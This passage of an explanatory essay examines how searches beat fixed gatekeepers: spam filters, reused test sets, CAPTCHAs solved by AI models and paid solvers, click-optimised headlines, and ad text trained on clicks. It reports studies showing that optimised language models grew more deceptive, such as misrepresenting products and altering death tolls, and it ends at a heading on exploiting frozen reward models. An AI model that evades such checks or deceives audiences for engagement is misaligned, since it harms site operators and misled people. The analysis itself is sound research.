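Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects a trick and then use that trick less. That is plausible, but some of the decline would have happened anyway. Guerra and colleagues also found that new rules mainly addressed kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, which fits developers' tendency to write a rule when a trick is common. If tricks go in and out of use on their own, most will decline after their peak whether or not anyone has written a rule.

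Their data also allow a rough estimate for one frozen filter. They sorted the spam into four groups by which releases caught it. The rules from June 2004 caught 83% of messages in one group and no more than 2% in the other three. By 2010, the first group made up only about 20% of spam. If the catch rate within each group stayed the same, the 2004 rules would have caught about 18% of the spam sent in 2010. If they caught between half and all spam when they were new, the fooled fraction after six years would be between 0.64 and 0.82.

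This estimate covers only the rules about content. SpamAssassin users also had blacklists and other checks, which Guerra and colleagues switched off because old versions were not always available. Few spammers in 2010 would have been trying to beat a six-year-old release. The old rules failed mostly because spammers had changed their messages in response to newer filters or for other reasons. A filter that spammers attack directly could fail much sooner.

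The contest over web addresses moved faster than the one over wording. Storm's pharmacy campaign used 557 domains, and one blacklist added each domain an average of 18 minutes after its first use. The spammers still kept each one for an average of 5.6 days. Email providers varied in how much they used blacklists, so emails linking to a listed domain could still reach some readers.

Storm's operators put little effort into the kind of search that Lowd and Meek simulated. Kreibich and colleagues report that the operators relied almost entirely on lists of interchangeable words and phrases, from which each hijacked computer randomly assembled slightly different messages. The researchers conclude that spammers could get past the filters of the time without very sophisticated methods. The laboratory figures therefore describe what a determined spammer could have done, and ordinary spammers may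 have found it easier to send more mail.

Disguise was still common in 2025. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined the bodies of real phishing emails and found that senders often combine several techniques in one message. Some pairs of techniques appeared together more often than chance would explain.

Language models have also made an older disguise cheaper. In 2005, Lowd and Meek noted that a filter might detect good words by looking for strings of unrelated words, and suggested that a spammer could use a language model to work them into plausible sentences. By 2026, Czybik and colleagues could have a model write a complete personalized email for about three cents. A spammer can now test many fluent versions of the same message, but rewording it doesn't help it pass checks on the sender's address or the links.

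### The same problem in any reused test

Learning from verdicts also spoils tests that nobody is trying to cheat. Machine-learning researchers usually keep some labelled examples out of training to measure a finished model's accuracy. If they test many models on the same examples and keep adjusting the models in response to the scores, the models may start to fit chance features of those examples. The resulting error is the gap between a model's score on the test and its accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

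With n test items and k queries, this error grows roughly like √((log k)/n) if the researchers choose all the queries in advance, but it can reach about √(k/n) if they use earlier answers to choose later queries. For 10,000 items and 1,000 queries, the first formula gives about 0.03 and the second about 0.32, ignoring constant factors. Increasing the queries to 4,000 leaves the first figure at about 0.03 but doubles the second.

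Suppose a test has 10,000 questions with two possible answers each, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set should score 50%, give or take about half a point. The best of the thousand will score about 51.6% by luck, an error of only 1.6 points.

But the guesser can do better by using all 1,000 scores. The guesser first reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which brings their scores above 50%. Every set now beats chance, by about 0.4 percentage points on average. For the final submission, the guesser answers each question the way most of the sets do. This submission scores about 60%, because the small advantages add up while the random errors tend to cancel out. On new questions, the guesser would still get only 50% right.

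The guesser exploits accidents in a finite sample, which shrink as the test gets longer, but the spammer exploits a real pattern, since words like "meeting" are more common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on ten times as many messages would have learned the same pattern. The formulas therefore can't predict how fast a spammer will beat a filter, and a longer list of examples won't protect a gatekeeper whose rule is a poor substitute for what people want.

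### Giving away less information

The owner of a test can make it last longer by revealing less in each answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why with a counting argument. If all the answers so far fit into b bits, the researcher could have seen at most 2^b different sequences of answers, and so could submit at most 2^b different models next. The chance that the next score is badly misleading is then at most 2^b times what it would be for a single model chosen in advance.

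A thousand yes-or-no answers take up 1,000 bits. With 10,000 test items, a standard bound then limits the error of the next score to about 0.19. Answers that are nearly always the same reveal very little. If the test raises an alarm at most ten times in those thousand answers, there are only about 2^78 possible sequences of answers, and the limit falls to about 0.05.

Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, uses this. The researcher submits a model, and the method compares its scores on the training data and the hidden test. If the scores are close, the researcher learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, which suggests that the model has fitted accidents in the training data, the researcher gets a score with random noise added. The number of queries the method can answer reliably grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of models that overfit this way stays within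 a limit that grows with n².

Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method working from n examples can accurately answer more than about n² queries from an adversary who already knows the full population those examples came from.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The random guesser would learn almost nothing, because hardly any of the 1,000 sets would improve on the previous best by that much. The error in the best score scales as the cube root of log(kn)/n, which is about 0.12 in the example, again ignoring constants. The Ladder does not guarantee accurate scores for any other submissions.

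A spam filter's verdicts are harder to hide, because anyone with an account can see whether a message arrived. Lowd and Meek considered having the filter give some wrong verdicts at random. They concluded that a spammer could send each test message several times and average the results, while the extra mistakes would still affect ordinary users.

### Why reused benchmarks have often held up

Researchers have reused some tests for years with far less damage than the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two popular image-recognition tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new ImageNet test was 11 to 14 points lower, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. If researchers had mainly been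 fitting accidents in the old test, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

A second study by Roelofs and colleagues the same year found little sign of serious overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test while the final ranking uses another. The evidence for language models is more mixed. When Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems in 2024 to match a well-known benchmark, several families of models did noticeably worse on them, though the leading models scored about the same. Some of the weaker models may have seen the old problems during training, which is a different problem from learning through repeated scores.

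Researchers who reuse a benchmark usually want a model that also works on new examples. They also tend to test similar models, so they learn much less from a thousand submissions than they would from a thousand unrelated guesses. A spammer has no reason to prefer an honest way of passing, and can choose each test message purely to learn from the filter's verdict. The good record of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a spam filter, or any other gatekeeper facing an opponent, will hold up as well.

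## How long each kind of CAPTCHA lasted

Spammers get past a filter by learning what it lets through. A CAPTCHA can also fail without anyone probing it, because it relies on a task that computers can't do yet, and computers get better at most tasks for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs.

### The bet behind the test

*CAPTCHA* (2003) set out the theory behind using such tasks to tell people from programs. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted the test's code to be public, with only the random choices behind each puzzle kept secret. A program with a high pass rate would then have to solve an open problem in AI. Either the test would keep out bots (programs posing as human visitors), or AI research would gain a useful solution to that problem.

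Nobody can prove that a task people can do is beyond all programs, because the brain can be regarded as a program. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore used a weaker standard, counting a task as hard if no current program could do it and AI researchers agreed that writing one would be difficult. They acknowledged that many of those researchers expected to solve every such task eventually. This matters less for a CAPTCHA than for encryption, because an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, while a CAPTCHA only has to work when a visitor answers it. A website can also switch to a new task once programs can do the old one.

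The bad items here are answers from bots, so the false acceptance rate is the share of puzzles that a bot solves. In *Building segmentation based human friendly human interaction proofs* (2005), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues suggested that bots should succeed at most once in 10,000 tries (0.01%) and people about 90% of the time. Because the starting rate is so close to zero, the fooled fraction is practically equal to the best bot's solve rate.

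Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy showed visitors one distorted word on a cluttered background. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik read the word correctly 92% of the time with methods developed for the broader problem of recognizing objects in cluttered scenes. They explain on their web page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that the same ideas had been used to match handwritten digits and find people in photographs. They adapted the method to the puzzle, for instance by using its list of 561 words. A bot that guessed from that list would be right once in 561 tries, already 18 times the limit on bots' success rate that Chellapilla and colleagues later proposed.

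Later attacks needed less adaptation. *Gotta CAPTCHA ’Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 77 CAPTCHA schemes, describes a program that used free online speech recognition to pass 85% of the audio puzzles Google released in 2017. By 2025, general-purpose AI models could solve many puzzles with no preparation. In *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven such models attempted 18 types of visual CAPTCHA with the instructions a human visitor would see. They solved 42.3% on the first try. Better instructions for each type raised the average only to 43.4%, so nearly all of the ability came from the models' general training.

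Some CAPTCHAs failed before machines could do the underlying task. Guerar and colleagues report that one program solved a popular sliding puzzle 65% of the time without recognizing anything in the picture, because a correctly placed piece left a measurable trace in the image file. Such breaks contribute little to AI research, and their dates reflect careless design more than progress in AI.

### From first use to first break

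The search engine AltaVista introduced the first practical CAPTCHA in 1997, and for more than a decade most designs used distorted text. After EZ-Gimpy, designers tried to make the letters hard to separate. Microsoft had used such a test since 2002 for services such as Hotmail. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, Yan and El Ahmad (2008) separated the letters correctly in over 90% of puzzles, taking about 80 milliseconds each, and estimated that a bot could solve more than 60% of the puzzles. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues described a generic method for solving text CAPTCHAs, and Google researchers reached 99.8% accuracy on the hardest text in Google's own reCAPTCHA.

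Google released reCAPTCHA v2 the same year. It asks visitors to tick a box while it scores their behaviour, then asks those who look suspicious to find, for example, all the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues built a program that solved 71% of the image puzzles. They also showed that a bot could pass as a person at the checkbox after nine days of automated browsing. Plesner and colleagues got through every session in 2024.

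Other companies turned to puzzles that require some reasoning, such as rotating an object until it matches another. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites a 2025 system that solved 64% of reasoning puzzles on average but took more than 100 seconds for each.

| Kind | Example | In use from | First published break | Years until break | Near-complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
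| Distorted text | Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy | 2000 | 2003, 92% | 3 | 2003 |
| Harder text | Microsoft's test | 2002 | 2008, over 60% | 6 | 2014, 99.8% on Google's hardest text |
| Image grid | reCAPTCHA v2 | 2014 | 2016, 71% | 2 | 2024, every session |
| Behavioural scoring | reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox | 2014 | 2016, no overall rate | 2 | By 2023, 100% |
| Interactive reasoning puzzles | Rotating or matching objects | By 2023 | By 2025, 64% | Unclear | 2026, 80–100% on some types |

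For tests whose starting date is known, the first published break came two to six years after they were introduced. The six-year figure for Microsoft's test is misleading because the company kept revising it. The version that Yan and El Ahmad attacked dated from the summer of 2007, so that version lasted about a year. Whole kinds of test lasted longer than any one version. Distorted text took 17 years to go from AltaVista's first puzzles to near-complete failure, and Google's image grid took ten.

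The image grid also declined more gradually than it appears to in the table. The 71% from 2016 is the success rate for single puzzles, while the 100% from 2024 is for whole sessions, in which the program could try again after a failure. A bot that solves 71% of puzzles gets at least one right in three tries about 98% of the time. For single puzzles, the published rates rose only from 71% in 2016 to 83% in 2020 and 88% in 2026.

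Plesner's result also depended on skipping puzzles about objects the program had not learned to recognize and on disguising the program's traffic. When the researchers left out one of the disguising measures, Google blocked the program after 20 runs.

### What biases the intervals

The real intervals may be shorter than the published ones, partly because publication takes time. The *New York Times* covered the defeat of EZ-Gimpy in December 2002, but the paper appeared in 2003. A bigger problem is that spammers don't publish their attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Evading CAPTCHA* (2008) describes bots that were already passing Gmail's test about one time in five, and reports successful attacks on Yahoo's and Hotmail's tests.

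Other biases make CAPTCHAs look weaker than they were. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked than attacks that failed, so the table over-represents CAPTCHAs that were broken. Spammers may also take years to adopt a laboratory attack, if they ever do. There is especially little evidence on newer designs. Guerar and colleagues complain that researchers keep attacking traditional CAPTCHAs and ignore newer ones that nobody has broken, so some newer designs may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them.

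The intervals also depend on what counts as a break. If a success rate of 0.01% is enough, guessing could beat EZ-Gimpy from its first day. Wang and colleagues count a type of puzzle as broken when models solve more than 40% on average. By that standard, Gmail's test was still intact in 2008, even though spammers needed only about five tries per account.

### People, bots and paid solvers

People are worse at CAPTCHAs than originally assumed. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds popular websites use, then compared the results with the best published figures for bots.

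| Test | People: seconds | People: success | Bots: seconds | Bots: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| GeeTest slider | 28–30 | not measured | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose rotation and selection puzzles | 18–42 | not measured | none published | none published |

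Bots also passed the reCAPTCHA checkbox every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because each bot figure comes from a program that researchers built to beat a particular test, sometimes an older version of it. Searles and colleagues measured how often participants who saw the same image of distorted text gave the same answer. Agreement averaged 65%, or 85% ignoring capitalization. The bots' lead on text is too large for capitalization to explain.

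Instead of writing a program, an attacker can use a service that pays people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade in 2010. Wang and colleagues, summarizing that study and others, report that paid solvers get 80% to 90% of puzzles right at the first try, take between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds, and cost about 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle. At one cent per puzzle and 85% accuracy, passing a thousand sign-up tests costs about $12.

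In these cases the CAPTCHA's result is correct, because a person really did solve the puzzle. But the website's operator wanted to know whether the visitor was a person, and the test can't show that. For anyone willing to pay someone to solve it, a CAPTCHA has therefore only ever been a small charge. It deters a spammer who expects to earn less than a cent from each account, but not one who expects to earn a dollar.

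Paid solving also makes the dates in the first table less important. Halligan, a general solver that researchers built on a commercial model in 2025, cost $2.40 per hundred puzzles, slightly more than the top price for human labour. An attacker who already pays people gains little from a new solver until it is cheaper or faster than they are. Solvers that run on the attacker's own computer avoid the per-puzzle fee.

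### Which types still held in 2026

In late 2025, AI models were good at recognizing objects but poor at tasks that required precise positions or counting. The seven models Wang and colleagues tested solved, on average, more than 40% of puzzles in 11 of the 18 types, including picking out an animal and completing a row of matching pictures. A bot that solves 40% of puzzles gets through within three tries 78% of the time. The models averaged below 20% on six types, including clicking objects in a given order, placing a dot at an exact spot and adding up dice.

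Even that result was fragile. When the researchers gave GPT-5, the best of the models, two solved examples of a rotation puzzle, its success rate on that type rose from zero to 50%. They tested only about 15 puzzles of each type, so the rates for each type are rough.

Newer models did much better on similar tasks a few months later. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% overall, including 98% of puzzles about choosing a missing patch and 97% of those about clicking parts of a photograph in order. GPT-5 had solved fewer than 30% of the comparable types in the earlier trial. The puzzles were not the same, so some of the improvement may be because the newer ones were easier. Opus 4.6 solved 62% of the puzzles in harder variants of five kinds.

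Checking how a puzzle was solved worked better than making the puzzle harder. When Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it followed certain rules, Opus 4.6's success rate on the eight kinds of puzzle tested fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model reached only 45%. But these models had not practised against the rules, and programs built to beat similar commercial checks have succeeded. Guerar and colleagues report that one program passed GeeTest's slider 96% of the time by imitating human movements.

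In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved every puzzle of one older type and 80% to 90% of another. To try to restore the gap between people and models, they created 27 new types, in which visitors might have to follow a moving shape or drag pieces of a picture into place. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and running it through the test cost over $3,100, so an attacker would do better to hire people.

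The low score is partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if another current model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved fewer than 30% of the examples in a pilot. They also tested general-purpose models, not programs trained on these puzzles, although the software that generates most of the types can produce endless training examples with answers. Many failures came from clumsy use of the web page. For example, a model would look at the right part of the picture and then press the submit button without dragging anything.

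Later models may not make that mistake, and more capable models have already replaced the ones in the trial. The new types have been public for less than a year. Google's image grid went two years before its first published break, so the new types' survival so far is weak evidence that they will last. A rate of 5.9% is also 590 times the old limit of 0.01%.

Salman and Bicakci built a solver in which a slow general model teaches a fast, specialized one, so the solver improves as it encounters more puzzles. It passed all 100 of its live sessions on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2. With images from about two puzzles, the fast model learned to recognize 96% of taxis, a category that was new to it. It recognized only 48% of boats, which look less alike and for which few images were available.

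The researchers also simulated a year in which the website altered its images every month to confuse the fast model. The model's accuracy on the altered images sometimes fell almost to zero, but it recovered after retraining in all 12 rounds, to between 60% and 64% on average. This part of the study was entirely offline, and a real website could change more than its images.

### Why harder tests shut people out

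Chellapilla and colleagues warned in 2005 that there may be no level of difficulty that is easy for people and hard for programs. The warning proved right for text CAPTCHAs. Guerar and colleagues report that the distortion designers added to stop programs also led people to make more errors.

Von Ahn and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, asking for several puzzles instead of one. In theory, this can turn any gap between the success rates of people and programs into a near-perfect test, but the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles, and a website wants to admit at least 90% of people and no more than 0.01% of bots. If bots solve 10%, it can require six right answers out of eight. If they solve 50%, it needs 26 out of 31, which takes over ten minutes at 20 seconds per puzzle. No number of puzzles is enough once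 bots do as well as people. At the rates Searles and colleagues give for the reCAPTCHA grid, 81% for people and 85% for bots, asking for more puzzles would shut out people faster than bots.

People also vary in ability, and the weaker solvers are the first to fail. Someone who solves 70% of puzzles would pass the eight-puzzle test 55% of the time, but the 31-puzzle test only 6% of the time. Visual puzzles are especially hard for people with poor sight. Older people tend to be slower. Searles and colleagues found that solving time on the harder setting of hCaptcha rose by 0.28 seconds per year of age, or 14 seconds over 50 years.

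In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started a paid task involving CAPTCHAs quit before the end. People who were given CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve them. A website that makes its test harder may therefore lose customers who could have passed it.

Several companies now try to avoid puzzles. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026) describes services that instead check a visitor's device, browsing behaviour and cookies, and whether the same internet address has sent many automated requests. Plesner told the magazine that a puzzle only highly educated people could solve would be little use, because everyone needs the internet. Many websites still use puzzles, partly because they are cheap and easy to set up.

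## How advertisement testing selects what people respond to

In advertising, the people who see an ad are the gatekeepers, and they let a message through by clicking on it. Advertisers show different versions to different people and keep the ones that get the most clicks. Because the test counts clicks regardless of why people clicked, it can favor deceptive messages even if nobody intends to deceive.

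### A/B tests and bandit algorithms

The standard method is the A/B test. Software shows each visitor one of two versions of a message at random, either a control (A) or a treatment (B). The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which the control displayed advertisements as usual and the treatment gave them longer titles. The website records how visitors respond and compares the two groups. Because visitors are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. The advertiser keeps the winner and can test it against a new version.

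When few people click, luck has a large effect on the measured click rate. If a message has a true click rate of 1.5% and 3,600 people see it, about 54 will click, give or take seven, so the measured rate could easily be 1.3% or 1.7%.

An A/B test also shows the worse version to half of the audience until the test ends. A bandit algorithm reduces that share by shifting visitors towards the better version during the test. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others in case one is better.

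A simple bandit algorithm shows 90% of visitors the message with the highest click rate so far and the other 10% a message picked at random. It updates the click rates after every view. Suppose one of four messages has a click rate of 2% and the other three have a rate of 1%. Splitting 40,000 visitors evenly among the messages would produce 500 clicks. Once the algorithm has found the best message, the same number of visitors would produce about 770.

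Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) note in *A/B Testing* that recommendation systems and marketing campaigns use bandit algorithms. A plain A/B test suits a company that will use the winner for much longer than the test lasts, because the clicks lost during the test then hardly matter.

### How much of a winner's lead is quality

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) points out that the winners of many tests are partly good ideas and partly lucky ones. If message scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

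The gains slow because very high scores are rare. About one message in 44 scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four.

Suppose that only a fifth of the variance in clicks reflects quality, meaning how well the message serves the people who click, and that everything else affecting clicks is unrelated to quality. On average, quality accounts for a fifth of any message's lead over the average message. The best of 100 messages scores 2.5 standard deviations above average, of which 0.5 comes from quality and 2.0 from other things. Testing 1,000 messages instead adds another 0.7 to the score, but only 0.15 of that comes from quality. The same calculation applies when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs from an AI model.

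The "other things" include luck and bait, which is anything that attracts clicks without serving the reader, such as exaggeration. Luck averages out over repeated tests, like the noise in an AI judge's scores, but bait remains, like the judge's bias. Suppose luck accounts for 30% of the variance and bait for 50%. Quality then contributes 0.5 to the lead of the best of 100 ads, bait 1.25 and luck 0.75. If the advertiser tests on an audience so large that luck no longer matters, quality contributes 0.6 and bait 1.5. A more accurate test therefore selects more strongly for bait as well as quality.

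In this example the winner is still better than the average message, as in the case Gao and colleagues worked out for reward models with independent noise. The winner can be worse, on average, than a message picked at random only if bait and quality have a strong enough negative correlation, for instance because the most clickable claims about a product are usually false.

### When a few ideas do far better than the rest

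Real tests sometimes produce extreme scores that would be very rare in a normal distribution. Azevedo and colleagues examined 1,466 tests of changes to Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users seemed to find what they wanted. The average change had almost no effect, while the best raised this share by 1.5%, 24 standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, the best of 1,466 would be a little over three standard deviations above the average.

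A distribution like this has heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. With tails as heavy as Azevedo and colleagues estimated for Bing, trying ten times as many ideas makes the best one almost six times as good. With a normal distribution, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 improves the best score by only about 30%. Heavy tails therefore give a searcher much more reason to keep trying new ideas.

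*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a company should test more ideas, possibly on fewer people each, when the benefits of its ideas have very heavy tails, so that a few ideas provide most of the total gain. A small test can miss a slight improvement but will usually detect a huge one. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes the paper's finding that the top 2% of Bing's ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

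A company with heavy-tailed results should assume that most small wins were luck and that most enormous ones would recur in another test. But an enormous win that recurs could still come from bait or a flaw in the measurement. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a change that slows a website but makes clicks easier to detect, so users seem more engaged even though the site has become worse. They removed tests with signs of technical problems before estimating the tails, because a few such errors could make the tails look heavier than they are.

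The Bing tests evaluated product changes, and the researchers warn against applying the results to smaller or newer products. But heavy tails seem to be common at large internet companies. The researchers' 2019 overview cites similar findings from Facebook and eBay.

### What won at Upworthy

The largest public record of tests on messages comes from Upworthy, an American media company known for its headlines. In *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021), Matias, Munger and colleagues published data from 32,487 tests run from January 2013 to April 2015, covering 150,817 combinations of headline and image. People saw these combinations 538 million times and clicked 8.2 million times.

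Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They chose the most promising for a test, which compared about five combinations on average. A dashboard showed the clicks as they came in, and the editors stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one of the combinations, usually the winner, or wrote new ones and tested again.

The average combination had about 3,570 viewers and 54 clicks, so luck must have decided many of the tests. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) gives three examples with four headlines each, in which the winner's click rate was 21% to 29% above the average of the four. With 3,570 viewers per headline and click rates as low as in these examples, chance alone would put the best of four identical headlines about 20% above their average.

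Larger differences are harder to dismiss. In another test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for the alternative, which asked supporters of the troops to give up 12 minutes for them.

Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of the tests together to find out what generally helped headlines win. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. These are relative changes, so a negative word would raise a rate of 1.50% to about 1.53%. Longer headlines and simpler wording also helped. Sad words raised the click rate, joyful and fearful words lowered it, and angry words had no clear effect. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) later found in the same archive that words about group identity add to the effect of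 negativity (*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*).

Upworthy's editors could see which headline had won a test, but they had to guess why. To reliably detect the effect of one negative word in a single test, they would have needed about 1.9 million viewers for each headline, over 500 times as many as they had. This may be why Upworthy's headlines still contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, although the company also wanted to be known for positive news.

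Matias (2024) reports that about 22% of the archive's tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, probably did not randomize visitors properly. The likely cause was a system for handling heavy traffic, which seems to have shown everyone the same version for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

The more serious limitation, as with other advertisement tests, is that the archive records only clicks, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

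### Training a model on clicks

An AI model can learn from thousands of past tests at once and pick up effects too small for an editor to notice. Meta tried this with a tool that suggests alternative wordings to Facebook advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, a variant of RLHF that uses clicks instead of raters' judgments.

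The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of old advertisements with the same image and target audience but different texts, so that it learned to predict which text had the higher click rate. In the final training step, they subtracted points for length because the language model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long. Another penalty kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

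Meta tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 versions of their ads. About half of the advertisers got suggestions from AdLlama, and the rest got them from a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from under 1% to about 13%.

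The comparison is between two AI models, so it does not show how much better AdLlama was than human writers. Advertisers could also edit or reject its suggestions before the public saw them. They created 18.5% more versions when they had AdLlama, which suggests they liked its suggestions better too.

This was only one round of search, because AdLlama learned from old advertisements and not from the results of its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding those results in future. They used clicks because purchases, which matter more to advertisers, are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not report whether the texts that got more clicks were as accurate as the others.

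### Optimizing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did check accuracy, but their audiences were AI models. They gave GPT-4o mini 20 personas and had it play customers, voters and social media users.

Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote the messages. For each real product description, a model wrote two sales pitches, and the simulated customers chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, but used candidates' biographies and news articles instead of product descriptions. Another AI model then checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

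The table gives results from the second version of the training. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
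| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Sales and votes rose along with deception, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these increases than for others. On social media, Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. In sales, Llama's misleading pitches rose only from about 23 to 27, and in two of the three runs of this check the rate was the same before and after training. Llama's social media posts even became more accurate while winning more users.

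The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. Training for the original personas made problems worse in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five kinds of problem. When the personas consisted only of details such as age, education and income, problems got worse in 13 of 20. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased with both audiences, but election disinformation did not increase on average with the purely demographic personas.

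El and Zou tested one of the trained models, Llama, on people, who preferred its new sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This suggests that the simulation was a good guide to which pitches people like. The trial did not compare how often people chose accurate and inaccurate pitches, so it does not show that they would fail to notice the false ones. Real customers can also look up a product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might reduce the deception.

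### How audiences change during the search

Unlike GPT-4o mini with a fixed set of personas, a real audience is not a fixed gatekeeper. People respond less and less to something harmless that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. Advertisers call the resulting loss of effect wear-out. For example, people clicked on website banner advertisements much more often when the format was new in the 1990s than they did later.

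Wear-out can affect a whole style as well as a single message. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click on an Upworthy story fell by about 27% for each standard deviation later it was published, which is roughly eight months if the stories were spread evenly over the period. At a gain of 2.3% per negative word, a headline would have needed about 14 more negative words to make up for that loss, and the average headline was only 15 words long.

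Robertson and colleagues think that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. Other publishers were copying it, so readers would have seen it more and more often elsewhere. But nobody assigned publication dates at random. Upworthy also changed its page layout during those years, and its audience may have changed as it grew. Staff also believed that the audience could shift from day to day. If a story about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans might temporarily make up most of the people in a test.

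A click rate may fall because readers have become better judges, or because they ignore everything in a familiar style, including articles they would have enjoyed. The false acceptance rate falls in both cases because it measures only the share of bad items that people accept, so a fall in that rate isn't enough to show that judgment has improved.

Publishers and platforms can also step in before readers lose interest. In March 2015, Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for the company's influence, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. Matias and colleagues report that Facebook altered its ranking system in 2016 to show fewer items in the style associated with Upworthy. The archive ends before Facebook's change, so that change cannot explain the decline in the data.

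Short tests are bad at detecting wear-out. The Bing tests lasted 11 days on average, and engineers mostly based their decisions on immediate results. They considered long-term engagement more important, but changes in it were very hard to detect. A company that works this way could keep choosing messages that do well for two weeks but badly after two months.

Suppose a winning headline starts with a click rate of 2.0%, which falls by a tenth each week, while the runner-up would get 1.5%. After three weeks, the winner is down to 1.46%, and the advertiser would do better to switch. The advertiser can't learn this from a plain A/B test that has already ended.

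A bandit algorithm keeps measuring, but it can react slowly if it weights old and new clicks equally. If a headline's click rate is 2% for its first 100,000 views and 1% after that, its overall average takes another 100,000 views to fall to 1.5%. Giving recent clicks more weight lets the algorithm switch sooner, but it then has less data for each decision and more often reacts to chance variation.

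## How fast training exploits a frozen reward model or AI judge

Frozen reward models and AI judges give the cleanest measurements of how fast a search finds text that fools a fixed gatekeeper. A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score on the thousandth submission as on the first, whereas human readers tire of a style of headline. Researchers can also query the model as often as they like, then repeat the whole search against a different one.

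### Why developers train against a copy of the rater

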